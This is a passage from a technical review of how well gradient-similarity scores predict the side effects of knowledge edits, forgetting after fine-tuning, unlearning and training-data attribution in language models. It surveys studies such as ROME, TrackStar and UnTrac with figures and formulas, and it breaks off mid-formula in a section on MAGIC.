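Among facts about the same subject, Takahashi and colleagues found that those damaged by an edit had relations more similar to the edited relation than the undamaged facts did. The average cosine similarity was 0.59 for damaged facts and 0.49 for undamaged facts in one model, 0.54 and 0.51 in another, and higher for damaged facts in all six models. Key overlap can't explain this difference, because it is the same for all facts about one subject. A plausible reason is that later layers use the value in similar ways for similar relations. If so, error signals could help rank these facts, provided a score combined them with the right residual.

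Edits to highly connected subjects also lowered the models' overall accuracy more. In the set of facts with a few very connected entities, the Spearman correlation between a subject's number of links and the loss of accuracy was 0.82 to 0.94. Much of this may be because an edit mainly damages facts about its own subject, so editing a subject with more facts damages more facts in total.

The near-perfect preservation of facts with the same relation may not fully extend to real knowledge. In a random graph, two subjects with the same relation usually have nothing else in common, whereas the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are both famous sights in Paris. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours as control facts because they expected them to be especially vulnerable. After ROME edits to GPT-2 Large, the model still gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer for 73.4 percent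 of them, compared with 75.7 percent before. The measured damage was small here too, although tests of this kind can miss a lot of damage.

### Where the score and the edit differ

Besides the covariance correction, GradSim differs from the effects of an actual edit in at least five ways. All five follow from the mathematics, but researchers have tested only some.

The residual comes from many optimisation steps, while GradSim uses a gradient from the starting point. ROME searches for the new value with up to 20 steps of Adam at a high learning rate, stopping early if its objective is low enough. The objective also penalises changes in what the model predicts after the subject's name followed by "is a". Even the first step differs in direction from the gradient, because Adam moves every entry by about the same amount. If the gradient's entries have a bell-shaped distribution, the cosine between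 it and that step is only about 0.8. Each later step follows a gradient from a new point. *SUIT* (2025), a more recent editor, finds its residual similarly, with similar penalties. Nobody seems to have measured how far such residuals end up from the initial error signal, so it is unknown how much this difference matters.

GradSim's formula also uses the gradient of the old answer, whereas the editor raises the probability of the new one. Reversing the sign of the score wouldn't fully correct for this. Suppose the old answer has probability *P* and the rest is spread thinly over many other tokens. At the model's output scores, the cosine between the gradients of the old and new answers is then

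$$-\frac{P}{\sqrt{1+P^2}}$$

The cosine similarity is −0.51 at *P* = 0.6 and −0.67 at *P* = 0.9, and it can never go below −0.71. At the output, the two gradients therefore point in partly opposing directions but are never exact opposites. The angle may differ at the edited layer. Qin and colleagues used the new answer to explain over-ripple errors, but they didn't test whether doing so improves predictions of side effects.

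Another difference is that GradSim covers all the model's parameters, while an edit changes few of them. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits a matrix with 1,600 × 6,400 entries, which is about 10 million, or 0.7 percent of the model's parameters. The gradients for the other 99.3 percent can therefore dominate the cosine without affecting the outcome. The comparison by Huang and colleagues appears to be the only direct test of this difference. It used only the edited layer's gradients, and gradient similarity still had the weaker association with damage. But it still used the old answer's gradient and the cosine, so it did not address the problems with either.

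Restricting a score to single layers is a problem for methods that edit several. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examined the changes that a long series of MEMIT edits made to five output matrices. Applied together, the changes lowered a measure of dispersion in the model's behaviour by 38 percent, but their separate effects added up to only about 3 percent. A first-order estimate always equals the sum of its parts over the layers, so it can't describe an effect like this. The measure concerned how the model handles evidence, not individual facts, but the result is a reason not to treat large accumulated edits as small steps.

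The cosine also leaves out the control fact's sensitivity. Takahashi and colleagues measured how far the final hidden state moved for a given movement in the subject's hidden state, which is close to sensitivity. In all six models, it was 15 to 28 percent higher for the facts that an edit damaged. But they measured it after the edit, and a changed answer usually involves a larger movement of the final state, so the comparison is partly circular. A better test would compare the cosine with the raw inner product on the same control facts, and no study of GradSim has done this.

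Finally, an unsigned logit shift also counts changes that hardly affect the answer. Suppose an edit raises the logit for "Syria" by 5 after a prompt about an unrelated actor's mother, where "Syria" had a probability of one in a million. The logit shift is at least 5, but the probability of "Syria" rises only to about 0.00015, and the correct answer loses almost no probability. This is probably not what limits GradSim in Baser and colleagues' tests, because GradSim did better on the logit shift than on the change in log-probability for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and editor.

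### Why GradSim suits propagation better

GradSim multiplies the key cosine by the error-signal cosine, and whether the second factor helps depends on how the two answers are related.

A propagation test examines the new answer to the related question. To first order, that answer's log-probability changes by *p* times $r \cdot \delta'_y$, where $\delta'_y$ is its error signal. The editor chose *r* to raise the probability of the edited fact's new answer, so *r* usually has a positive inner product with that answer's error signal. If the two new answers are the same, as in a test that uses another name for the subject, their error signals should be very similar, and the related answer's probability should rise too. If the answers are different but connected, like "Syria" and "Arabic", the signals may still partly agree. A high error-signal cosine is therefore evidence that the related fact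 will change as it should.

The name of DiCaprio's mother has no such connection with "Syria". Its error signal could agree with the residual, oppose it or be perpendicular to it, and we can infer little about which from its cosine with the error signal for "United States". For a fact like this, the error-signal cosine mostly adds noise to the key cosine, and the noise can completely hide the useful part of the score. If the error-signal cosine averages zero at every level of key overlap, the Pearson correlation between GradSim and key overlap is zero, even though key overlap is one of GradSim's two factors. If the error-signal cosine is instead a positive constant, as it nearly would be for a set of aliases, the correlation is 1.

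Real data should fall between these extremes. Some control facts in a large corpus share the edit's relation or answer, so their error signals would be positively related to the edit's. This may be one reason Baser and colleagues found moderate rather than zero correlations for GradSim.

The same reasoning may explain why Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on facts that should have stayed the same. All of those facts concern the edited subject, so most of them should have high key overlap with the edit. They differ mainly in how each answer responds to the residual, which the old answers' gradients predict poorly. Key overlap alone would probably not have ranked them well either. It should be more useful for facts about other subjects, where it varies much more.

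High key overlap can help or harm an edit. *TANSAR* points out that in linear memories, correlated keys let a stored fact be recalled from a reworded prompt but also cause interference between different facts. An editor that removed all overlap would eliminate both effects at the edited layer, and the edit would then work only for prompts that produced almost exactly the original key.

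## Gradient similarity and forgetting after fine-tuning

In a test covering about 12 million pairs of a task and a text, gradient similarity had almost no relationship with forgetting, the fine-tuning counterpart of an edit's side effects. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data by taking gradient steps, whereas ROME solves an equation. If that difference were the only reason GradSim predicted side effects poorly, gradient similarity should predict forgetting much better. But a fine-tuning run takes many steps, and gradients from the start of the run soon go out of date.

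### Forgetting after 85 tasks

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo language models separately on each of 85 tasks, including translation, summarisation and question answering. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could check what each run made the model forget, using 141,876 passages from Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus.

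The measure of forgetting is the rise in a passage's log perplexity, which is the average of −log P over its tokens. A rise of 0.1 means that a typical token has become about 10 percent less likely. The results form a matrix with one row for each task and one column for each passage.

For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, they then correlated these entries with four measures of how closely a task and a passage are related:

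| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product of the passage's gradient and the task's gradient | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| Inner product of the passage's gradient and the actual weight change | −0.003 | −0.009 |
| Similarity of final-layer representations | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Similarity of wording | −0.049 | −0.035 |

Jin and Ren set the signs of the two gradient measures so that a positive correlation means success. A Spearman correlation of 0.052 is barely better than chance.

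The raw inner product that Jin and Ren used also predicted almost none of the forgetting, even though it keeps the passage's sensitivity, so the failure is not confined to GradSim. Comparing representations doesn't always work either. CLaRE's correlations with the size of side effects averaged 0.83 for edits, but the representation measure here reached only 0.02. Unlike that measure, CLaRE uses a middle layer at the end of a subject's name, which suits an edit to a nearby matrix much better than a fine-tuning run that changes every layer.

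Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the low coefficients. When Jin and Ren repeated the fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo on eight tasks with a different random seed, forgetting in the two sets of runs correlated at 0.94.

Pooling all the tasks may have made the gradient measure look worse than it is. Xia and colleagues found that short responses have larger gradients, and many of the 85 tasks have answers of only a word or two. These tasks would have large inner products with many passages even if they caused little forgetting. The measure might score higher than 0.052 at ranking passages within a single task.

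The second row of the table is the most surprising. It uses the actual weight change, so its poor result can't be due to the optimizer moving in a different direction from the starting gradient. Two possible reasons are curvature and the random projection that Jin and Ren used to shrink each vector of about a billion entries before storing it. Projecting to *d* dimensions adds an error of about 1/√*d* to a cosine, or 0.011 for *d* = 8,192. The true cosine between a gradient and a weight change could easily be smaller than that, in which case the error would hide it.

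### Fragile passages and harmful tasks

Forgetting nevertheless followed simple patterns. Jin and Ren approximated each entry $z_{ij}$ of the matrix, the forgetting of passage *j* after task *i*, by a sum of *r* products:

$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,j}$$

The number of products, *r*, is the rank of the approximation. At rank 1, each task has a single number α for how much forgetting it causes, and each passage has a single number β for how fragile it is. If one passage has a β of 0.2 and another 0.1, the model forgets the first twice as much as the second, whether it learns translation or summarisation. The rank-1 approximation explained more than half of the variation in forgetting (R² above 0.5). At rank 3, R² was about 0.69.

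Fragility may explain less than half of the variation, because α also contributes. If every passage suffered equally but some tasks did more harm than others, a rank-1 model would still fit perfectly. Even so, the result shows that much of forgetting doesn't depend on how a particular task relates to a particular passage.

A cosine between two gradients has no separate term for α or β. It could reflect fragility only if the gradients of fragile passages happened to oppose those of most tasks. The raw inner product includes the magnitude of the passage's gradient, but the correlation of 0.061 suggests that this magnitude is a poor measure of fragility over a whole run.

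The match between task and passage seems to matter more in newer models. On the same 19 tasks, rank-3 approximations had an R² above 0.88 for the older Pythia and MPT models, about 0.75 for OLMo-7B and about 0.65 for OLMo 2. The match matters less at a higher learning rate. Raising the rate for OLMo-7B from 0.000002 to 0.000005 caused much more forgetting and increased R² from 0.75 to 0.96.

Predicting how much overall harm a fine-tuning run will do is a separate problem, also unsolved. One proposal is to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far fine-tuning moves the model's predictions on the new training data. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger divergence was associated with more forgetting of instruction-following and mathematics after training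 on one dataset, but often with less forgetting after training on another. Each correlation used only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

### Predicting forgetting from earlier runs

Jin and Ren used the low-rank pattern to predict forgetting for new tasks. They fine-tuned the model on a new task, measured the forgetting of 30 random passages, and estimated the forgetting of the other passages from the matrix of earlier tasks. Streaming services use the same technique, matrix completion, to predict a viewer's film ratings from a few of that viewer's known ratings and the ratings of other viewers.

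They also predicted which questions an instruction-tuned OLMo-7B would stop answering correctly. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted cases that were correct with the share of actual cases found, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing scored 6.4, and matrix factorization, a form of matrix completion based on the formula above, scored 58.2. A method that learned to compare the texts of the task and the question scored 55.5.

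A much simpler additive model, which sums one number for the task and one for the question, scored 55.8. This was about as good as the text comparison, even though the model does not include any information about how the task and question are related. For passages, the advantage of matrix factorization over the additive model ranged from almost nothing on OLMo-1B to a 22 percent smaller error on MPT. Combining matrix completion with the text comparison improved most results slightly, so the relationship between task and text provides some extra information.

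Engineers often reduce forgetting by replaying old examples, which means mixing them into the new training data. In most of the settings tested, replaying the passages that matrix factorization predicted would be most forgotten reduced forgetting of other passages more than replaying random ones did. Choosing passages by gradient inner products was no better than choosing them at random.

However, matrix completion can't replace a score computed before any change to the model, because it needs data from earlier runs and from at least the start of the new one. In the faster version, Jin and Ren made their predictions after the first 10 percent of the training steps.

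### Forecasts from logits and representations

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, had earlier studied smaller updates, closer to knowledge edits. They corrected one wrong answer at a time, using 30 training steps, or 100 if they trained only the output layer. They then tried to predict which of 3,600 examples from the model's earlier training it would start getting wrong. This usually happened to 1 to 10 percent of the examples.

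The idea came from a correction to FLAN-T5, a model that Google trained to follow instructions. Correcting its answer to a multiple-choice question about research methods also changed its answer to whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. On the corrected question, the logits for "not" and "duplicates" fell by 3.38 and 3.78, with no visible effect because both words were already very unlikely there. On the weight-loss example, they fell by only 0.26 and 0.40, but this was enough to put "not" ahead of "duplicates" and reverse the answer.

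About a tenth of the logit change had therefore carried over from one example to the other. The neural tangent kernel, Θ, gives a formula for this share. If *f* is the vector of logits, *x* the corrected example and *y* another example, then to first order

$$\Delta f(y) \approx \Theta(y, x)\,\Theta(x, x)^{-1}\,\Delta f(x)$$

This is a version of Charpiat and colleagues' ratio for many outputs at once. It predicts the change in *y* from the change in *x*, so it doesn't need the step size.

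In one case, the formula stays exact for any number of steps. Suppose plain gradient descent trains only the output layer and the answer is a single token. The final hidden states, $h_x$ and $h_y$, don't change, and every step adds a multiple of $h_x^{\top}$ to each row of the output matrix. The share is then

$$\frac{h_x \cdot h_y}{\|h_x\|^2}$$

This has the same form as ROME's interference coefficient without the covariance correction. When training also changes earlier layers, the hidden states change and the formula is only approximate.

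Computing the full kernel took too much computation, so Jin and Ren tried three forecasting methods that needed less. The first replaced the kernel with the model's own final-layer representations. The second used another language model, trained to produce better representations for the same purpose. The third skipped the logits and learned to predict forgetting directly from the inner product of two representations, plus a term for how often each example had become wrong after earlier corrections. The table gives their F1 scores and that of a baseline that uses only this frequency.

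| Model and trained part | Past frequency | Logits, original representations | Logits, learned representations | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output layer | 63.0 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| BART0, all parameters | 55.8 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, output layer | 60.0 | 68.4 | 61.1 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | 43.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all parameters | 48.4 | 12.7 | 40.9 | 51.5 |
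| FLAN-T5 3B, output layer | 63.6 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 65.9 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 17.5 | 31.4 | 43.0 |

(LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains small matrices added to the model instead of the original weights.)

The logit forecast with the original representations worked fairly well when only the output layer changed, as the theory predicts, but did much worse when training also changed deeper layers. Learning the representations restored its performance on BART0 but not on FLAN-T5. Direct prediction beat the frequency baseline in every setting, but by less than 5 points in all but one of the FLAN-T5 settings.

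How often an example had been forgotten before mattered most on tasks unlike those used to fit the forecasts. On these tasks, direct prediction scored 50.1 on BART0 with the frequency term and 34.9 without it, while past frequency alone scored 46.2. The learned relationships between pairs of examples did not transfer well, but some examples remained easy to forget across tasks.

### Why the estimate goes out of date

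In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) examined how an accurate local estimate can still fail to predict forgetting. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on new facts and tracked 64 old facts in each run. For each old fact, they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable of three wrong answers. The model has forgotten the fact once the margin falls below zero.

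Su and Zhang's estimate used more information than a pair of starting gradients. They took a reference run of 40 steps, made small changes to the parameters at several points along it, and replayed the remaining steps to see how each margin responded. The resulting first-order model predicted the effects of other small changes very well, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998 at the main learning rate. But five predictions about forgetting based on this model missed the criteria they had set in advance. One missed narrowly, with an average error of 0.060 against a limit of 0.05. Another involved a score for ranking facts by prediction error, whose correlation with the errors fell from 0.64 to 0.08 on new facts.

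The main problem was that fine-tuning changed the parameters by much more than the distances over which the estimate had been checked. In the smallest model, Su and Zhang had checked it for parameter changes of length up to 0.08, where its relative error was already 0.37. Random differences in the training batches alone moved the parameters by about 0.77 over 40 steps, and forgetting a typical fact required a change of about 1.4. If the relative error came from curvature and kept growing in proportion to distance, the error at 1.4 would be more than six times the estimate.

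Gradients also change during fine-tuning. Su and Zhang calculated *R*, the amount by which changes in a fact's response during the reference run could shift its margin. They compared *R* with *a*, the distance between the fact's lowest margin in that run and a boundary just above zero. In later test runs, which used the same data in a different order, the models forgot none of the 1,436 facts with *R* below *a*. Of the facts with *R* at least 16 times *a*, they forgot 63 percent in at least one run.

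This is good evidence that a first-order model can identify some safe facts, although it needs a reference run on the same new data. The margin *a* alone explains part of the success, since a fact with a small margin is easy to lose. In five of six settings, the margin ranked facts by risk better than a bound based on the first-order model did.

Some of the change in the gradients is predictable. In the kernel form of the inner product, $r_x^{\top}\,\Theta(x, y)\,r_y$, the vector $r_x$ shrinks as the answer to *x* becomes more likely, so the gradient from *x* shrinks too, even if the kernel stays the same. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that in a network trained on handwritten digits, the kernel's size changed a great deal, but which digits most affected each other stayed much the same after the early epochs.

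*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) applied the same step-by-step analysis to language models. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on prompts with a preferred response to each, and tracked the probabilities of other responses. Rephrased versions of the preferred response first became more likely and then less likely. They suggest that training on the preferred response at first makes similar responses more likely too, but that this effect weakens as the model becomes confident, while the requirement that probabilities sum to one keeps lowering the probabilities of the alternatives.

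A score computed once at the start has a single sign, so it can't predict a rise followed by a fall. Control facts may not follow this exact pattern, because each has its own prompt, while the rephrasings compete with the preferred response for probability after the same prompt.

The optimizer is another source of error. Su and Zhang found that with plain gradient descent, doubling a small parameter change roughly doubled its effect on a fact's margin, even 40 steps later. With Adam, the effect stopped being proportional to the change after about ten steps. A small early change also enters Adam's running averages, so it can alter the direction of later steps.

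### Where gradients do help predict forgetting

The best evidence for gradient similarity comes from Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. They fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions it had answered incorrectly. For each question it had answered correctly, they computed the inner product between that question's gradient and the average gradient of the fine-tuning set. The first-order estimate predicts that the model will get worse on questions with negative products. Among these, they compared the third with the most negative products to the third with products closest to zero.

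In all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, the model forgot a larger share of the questions with strongly negative products than of those with weakly negative products. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 forgot 36 percent of the first group and 0.9 percent of the second. The gap was small in only one combination, a Llama model on medical questions, where the model forgot 12.6 percent and 11.1 percent.

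These results seem to conflict with the near-zero correlations on OLMo, probably partly because the tests differ. Yang and colleagues compared questions of one format from one dataset, whereas Jin and Ren compared varied tasks with passages from across a pretraining corpus. Comparing the top and bottom thirds also leaves out the middle third, where differences are hardest to predict.

Fragility may also explain part of the success, because the raw product depends on the length of each question's gradient as well as its direction. When a model gives a question's right answer a probability of only 0.4, the question tends to have a long gradient, and a small change is enough to make the answer wrong. Repeating the comparison with cosines, which ignore length, would show how much the direction matters.

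Yang and colleagues also split each inner product into the contributions of individual parameters. For Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, the positive contributions added up to 710 and the negative ones to −1,242, for a total of −532. A total like this is sensitive to the optimizer. If Adam's rescaling doubled the positive contributions and left the negative ones unchanged, the total would become 178, and the prediction would change from harm to benefit.

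They then froze the parameters with negative contributions during training. In the same setting, the number of forgotten questions fell from 193 to zero, and the model learned 189 new questions instead of 127. This is evidence that conflicting gradients help cause forgetting. However, they measured forgetting on the same questions they used to compute the gradients, so the result is stronger evidence that gradients can be used to prevent known damage than that they can predict unknown damage.

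Unlearning provides another test, because many unlearning methods reverse ordinary training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, used a model that had learned facts about invented authors. They took gradient steps that raised the loss on half the facts it knew about 20 of these authors, and recomputed the relevant inner products at every step. After 60 steps, the average probability of the answers had fallen from nearly 1 to 0.31 for the targeted facts. It was 0.62 for the other facts about the same authors and 0.66 for facts about different authors. The inner products had the same pattern, with almost no extra overlap between facts about the same author.

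This is very different from ROME, whose edits mainly damage other facts about the same subject. A likely reason is that ROME changes one matrix at a key that all those facts share, while these unlearning steps aren't restricted to one such key.

Kim and colleagues also trained the model to "forget" facts that it had never learned. Adding these to the targeted facts lowered the average probability for the different authors to 0.41, compared with 0.66 without them. The gradients of the never-learned facts had much larger inner products with those of the facts to be kept. Kim and colleagues argue that these gradients overlap broadly with other knowledge because there is no specific memory to remove. A simpler possible explanation is that the gradients are longer because the model gives these answers low probabilities, and the inner products weren't normalised for length.

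They describe the inner product as a diagnostic for a single step, not a whole run. Someone who only wants to monitor damage could measure the loss on the retained facts without computing their gradients. The inner product is more useful for changing a step before taking it. *GRU* (2025) adjusts each unlearning step so that its inner product with the gradient of the retained data doesn't predict harm, much as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did for sequences of tasks. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) tracks similar products step by step to compare unlearning methods.

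*Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) also accounts for the optimizer's rescaling of each parameter when measuring angles. A step perpendicular, in this sense, to the gradients on the retained data leaves the loss on that data unchanged to first order.

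## Gradient similarity in tracing answers to training examples

Researchers developed gradient products mainly to find the training examples behind a model's prediction. This can mean examples that state the fact, such as a sentence calling Copenhagen the capital of Denmark, or examples that change the answer. An example changes the answer if the model would give "Copenhagen" a different probability had training left the example out or used it once more. If a thousand passages state a fact, removing one changes almost nothing. A passage that only repeats the name "Copenhagen" can make that answer more likely after many prompts about Denmark.

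A method can do well by one standard and badly by the other. The second matters more for side effects, because a side effect is a change in an answer.

### The first fact-tracing benchmark

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) used the first standard in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model from Google, on Wikipedia sentences and kept only the questions it could answer afterwards but not before. For each question, a good method should rank the sentences that state the relevant fact above the others. They scored methods by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, averaged over questions.

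BM25 scored highest, at 0.78. It is a decades-old search formula that counts shared words, giving rare words more weight, and it doesn't use the language model. The cosine version of TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, scored 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.62 with checkpoints from pre-training. Hidden-state similarity scored 0.64 and 0.61.

On invented facts the order reversed, and TracIn did better than BM25. Akyürek and colleagues made up 5,000 entities, each with several written forms such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that a question and its source shared fewer words. On average, 99.5 percent of the ten sentences that TracIn ranked highest stated the fact, compared with 52 percent for BM25. They attribute the difference to saturation as well as wording. A model has only a small gradient for an answer it already nearly knows, which gives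 gradient methods little signal, but the invented facts were completely new to the model.

In the test on real facts, normalisation had a large effect with pre-training checkpoints. Replacing the cosine with the inner product lowered TracIn's score by 0.33, and leaving out the optimizer's rescaling lowered it by 0.07. With fine-tuning checkpoints, both drops were smaller than the variation between runs.

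TracIn worked best on the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. This suggests that much of the signal came from shared words. However, *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) reports that middle attention layers often give more reliable influence estimates.

### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended gradient-based tracing to a full pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and searched all of it for the sources of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, takes the cosine between two corrected gradients, *G*(*x*) for a passage and *G*(*y*) for a question with its answer:

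$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \ell(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The correction has three steps:

1. It divides each gradient entry by the square root of *V*, the optimizer's running average of that entry's square. Parameters with large gradients for nearly every text then count for less.
2. It multiplies the result by a random matrix *P*, which shrinks billions of entries to 65,536 so that the vectors can be stored.
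3. It multiplies by $R^{-1/2}$, where *R* records how the shrunken entries vary together across many examples. *R* is an approximation to the curvature of the loss.

Chang and colleagues estimate *R* from a mixture of the test questions, weighted at 90 or 99 percent, and the training passages. All the questions about a relation share a template, such as "is located in the following country". Without this mixture, passages that merely resembled the template ranked high for many questions.

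To measure a retrieved passage's influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recorded the change in the answer's probability. They averaged this change over the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
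| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 points |
| Gradient inner product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 points |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

The inner product and cosine in this table already include the optimizer correction. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the answer about 2.5 times as much as BM25's.

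BM25's retrieval errors can't explain this gap. In a smaller search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved. Many of TrackStar's passages were loosely relevant, such as one that gave a Dutch writer's birthplace as Amsterdam when the question was about his native language. Others had no visible connection, such as a podcast announcement for the question of where Cadillac was founded. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often for larger models and later in training.

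The influence test measures the effect of one step from the weights at which the gradients were taken, which is almost exactly what gradient methods estimate. The test therefore favours these methods, which makes the inner product's poor result surprising. Chang and colleagues found that the inner product often retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. To first order, such passages should still have large effects, but only if the step grows with the gradient, and Adafactor, the optimizer they used, limits the size of each update. If all steps had the same length, the predicted change in a given answer would be proportional to the cosine instead of the inner product. The test also provides little evidence about what would happen if pretraining had left a passage out.

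With raw gradients, the top ten sentences in the smaller search raised the answer's probability by 0.35 points. Normalising the gradients increased this to 0.65, and adding the optimizer correction increased it to 0.71. Combining normalisation with a curvature matrix based only on training examples gave 0.85. Using all three gave 0.87, so the optimizer correction added little once curvature was included.

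Test scores also depend heavily on the number of candidates. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when the right sentences were mixed with about 300 distractors, as in Akyürek and colleagues' setup, but only 0.001 in the search over all 19.6 million sentences.

### Removing facts and retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, first checked whether particular sentences had taught a model a fact. They trained a GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia and took the facts it had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They then removed every sentence that named both entities in a fact, as well as sentences that named only one if that entity was not too common, and trained a second model on the rest.

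Judging by the accuracy figures, the first model knew roughly 660 of the facts that the corpus supported, and the second model lacked only 261 of these. The second model still knew the others after nearly every sentence that could have stated them was removed, perhaps because it could guess the answers from related patterns.

For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, the best method still recovered few of them. At most 26 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both entities. On a second corpus, which had only 52 such facts, the figure was 35 percent. TrackStar did best on facts, closely followed by K-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer. An uncorrected gradient cosine was consistently the weakest of the three. (Sindlinger and colleagues call this cosine GradSim as well, but it compares a training sentence with a question, not two facts in the same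 model.)

On Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the sentences K-FAC ranked highest named only one of the fact's two entities. About 22 percent were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", most of which named an entity from the fact. One proposed explanation for the fragments is normalisation, since one name accounts for much of the gradient of a very short text. The cosine can therefore favour fragments, whereas the inner product favours long passages.

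The same methods did better on some points of grammar. When the removed sentences contained a construction like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten were sentences of that type. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also tested influence scores for grammar by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. It warns that this validation doesn't show that the scores predict how large a removal's effect will be.

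Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, report one of the clearest failures of plain gradient products. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with more than ten times as many harmless ones. The model then complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. But when they used the inner product of gradients to trace harmful answers to training examples, a harmful example ranked first in only 0.1 percent of cases. The figure for the Mistral model was 21 percent.

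Hidden-state similarity succeeded in at least 96 percent of cases on both models. This resembles CLaRE's advantage over GradSim, but a method can score well on this test by recognising harmful text. The test doesn't show which individual examples had the most effect.

### UnTrac

Another way to estimate a training dataset's influence is to make the model unlearn it, a method Isonuma and Titov (2024) call UnTrac in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*. UnTrac takes gradient steps that raise the loss on the training dataset, then measures how much the loss on a test dataset has changed. A variant, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test dataset instead and measures the change in loss on each training dataset, so it needs only one unlearning run per test dataset.

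To first order, a single plain gradient step of UnTrac would give the same ranking as the inner product between the two datasets' gradients. Isonuma and Titov call this product GradDot and the corresponding cosine GradCos. UnTrac differs from both because it takes many steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

They trained a 125-million-parameter model on eight datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. To find each dataset's true influence, they retrained the model without it for the same number of steps and measured the change in loss on toxic text (ToxiGen), gender-stereotyped text (WinoBias) and false answers (TruthfulQA). The table shows the Pearson correlation between estimated and true influence, first with datasets of equal size and then with unequal ones.

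| Method | ToxiGen | WinoBias | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDot | −0.12 / −0.25 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.16 / −0.52 |
| GradCos | −0.05 / −0.34 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.45 / −0.40 |
| TracIn | 0.21 / −0.19 | 0.08 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.08 |
| UnTrac | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.81 / 0.28 | 0.58 / 0.36 |

Of the five methods, only UnTrac and its variant, UnTrac-Inv, had clearly positive correlations in every test. But Isonuma and Titov chose UnTrac's settings on ToxiGen, which gave it an advantage there. On the other two test sets, the correlations average 0.46 for UnTrac and 0.51 for UnTrac-Inv, compared with 0.27 for GradCos and 0.12 for GradDot. These figures are imprecise because there were only eight datasets. With that few, a single correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

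GradCos did well in an easier test. Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on four small tasks, two similar to the test task and two unrelated to it. They varied the answer format independently of task similarity, so a method that relied only on the format would fail. In both versions of the test, GradCos ranked all four tasks in the same order as retraining. UnTrac ranked the similar tasks apart from the unrelated ones but swapped the two unrelated tasks, whose true influences were almost equal. Averaging gradients over 256 examples per task probably helped GradCos, as it did in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's work on sequences of tasks.

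The optimizer made a large difference to UnTrac. Its correlation on ToxiGen was 0.42 with Adam but −0.15 with plain gradient steps. Both used the same learning rate, at which Adam moves the parameters much further, so the difference may reflect how far the parameters moved as much as the direction they moved in.

### Following the whole training run

The most accurate method in recent tests is also based on a first-order estimate, but a different one. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example *i* a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and treat the final loss *f* on a test question as a function of these weights. Then

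$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1)$$

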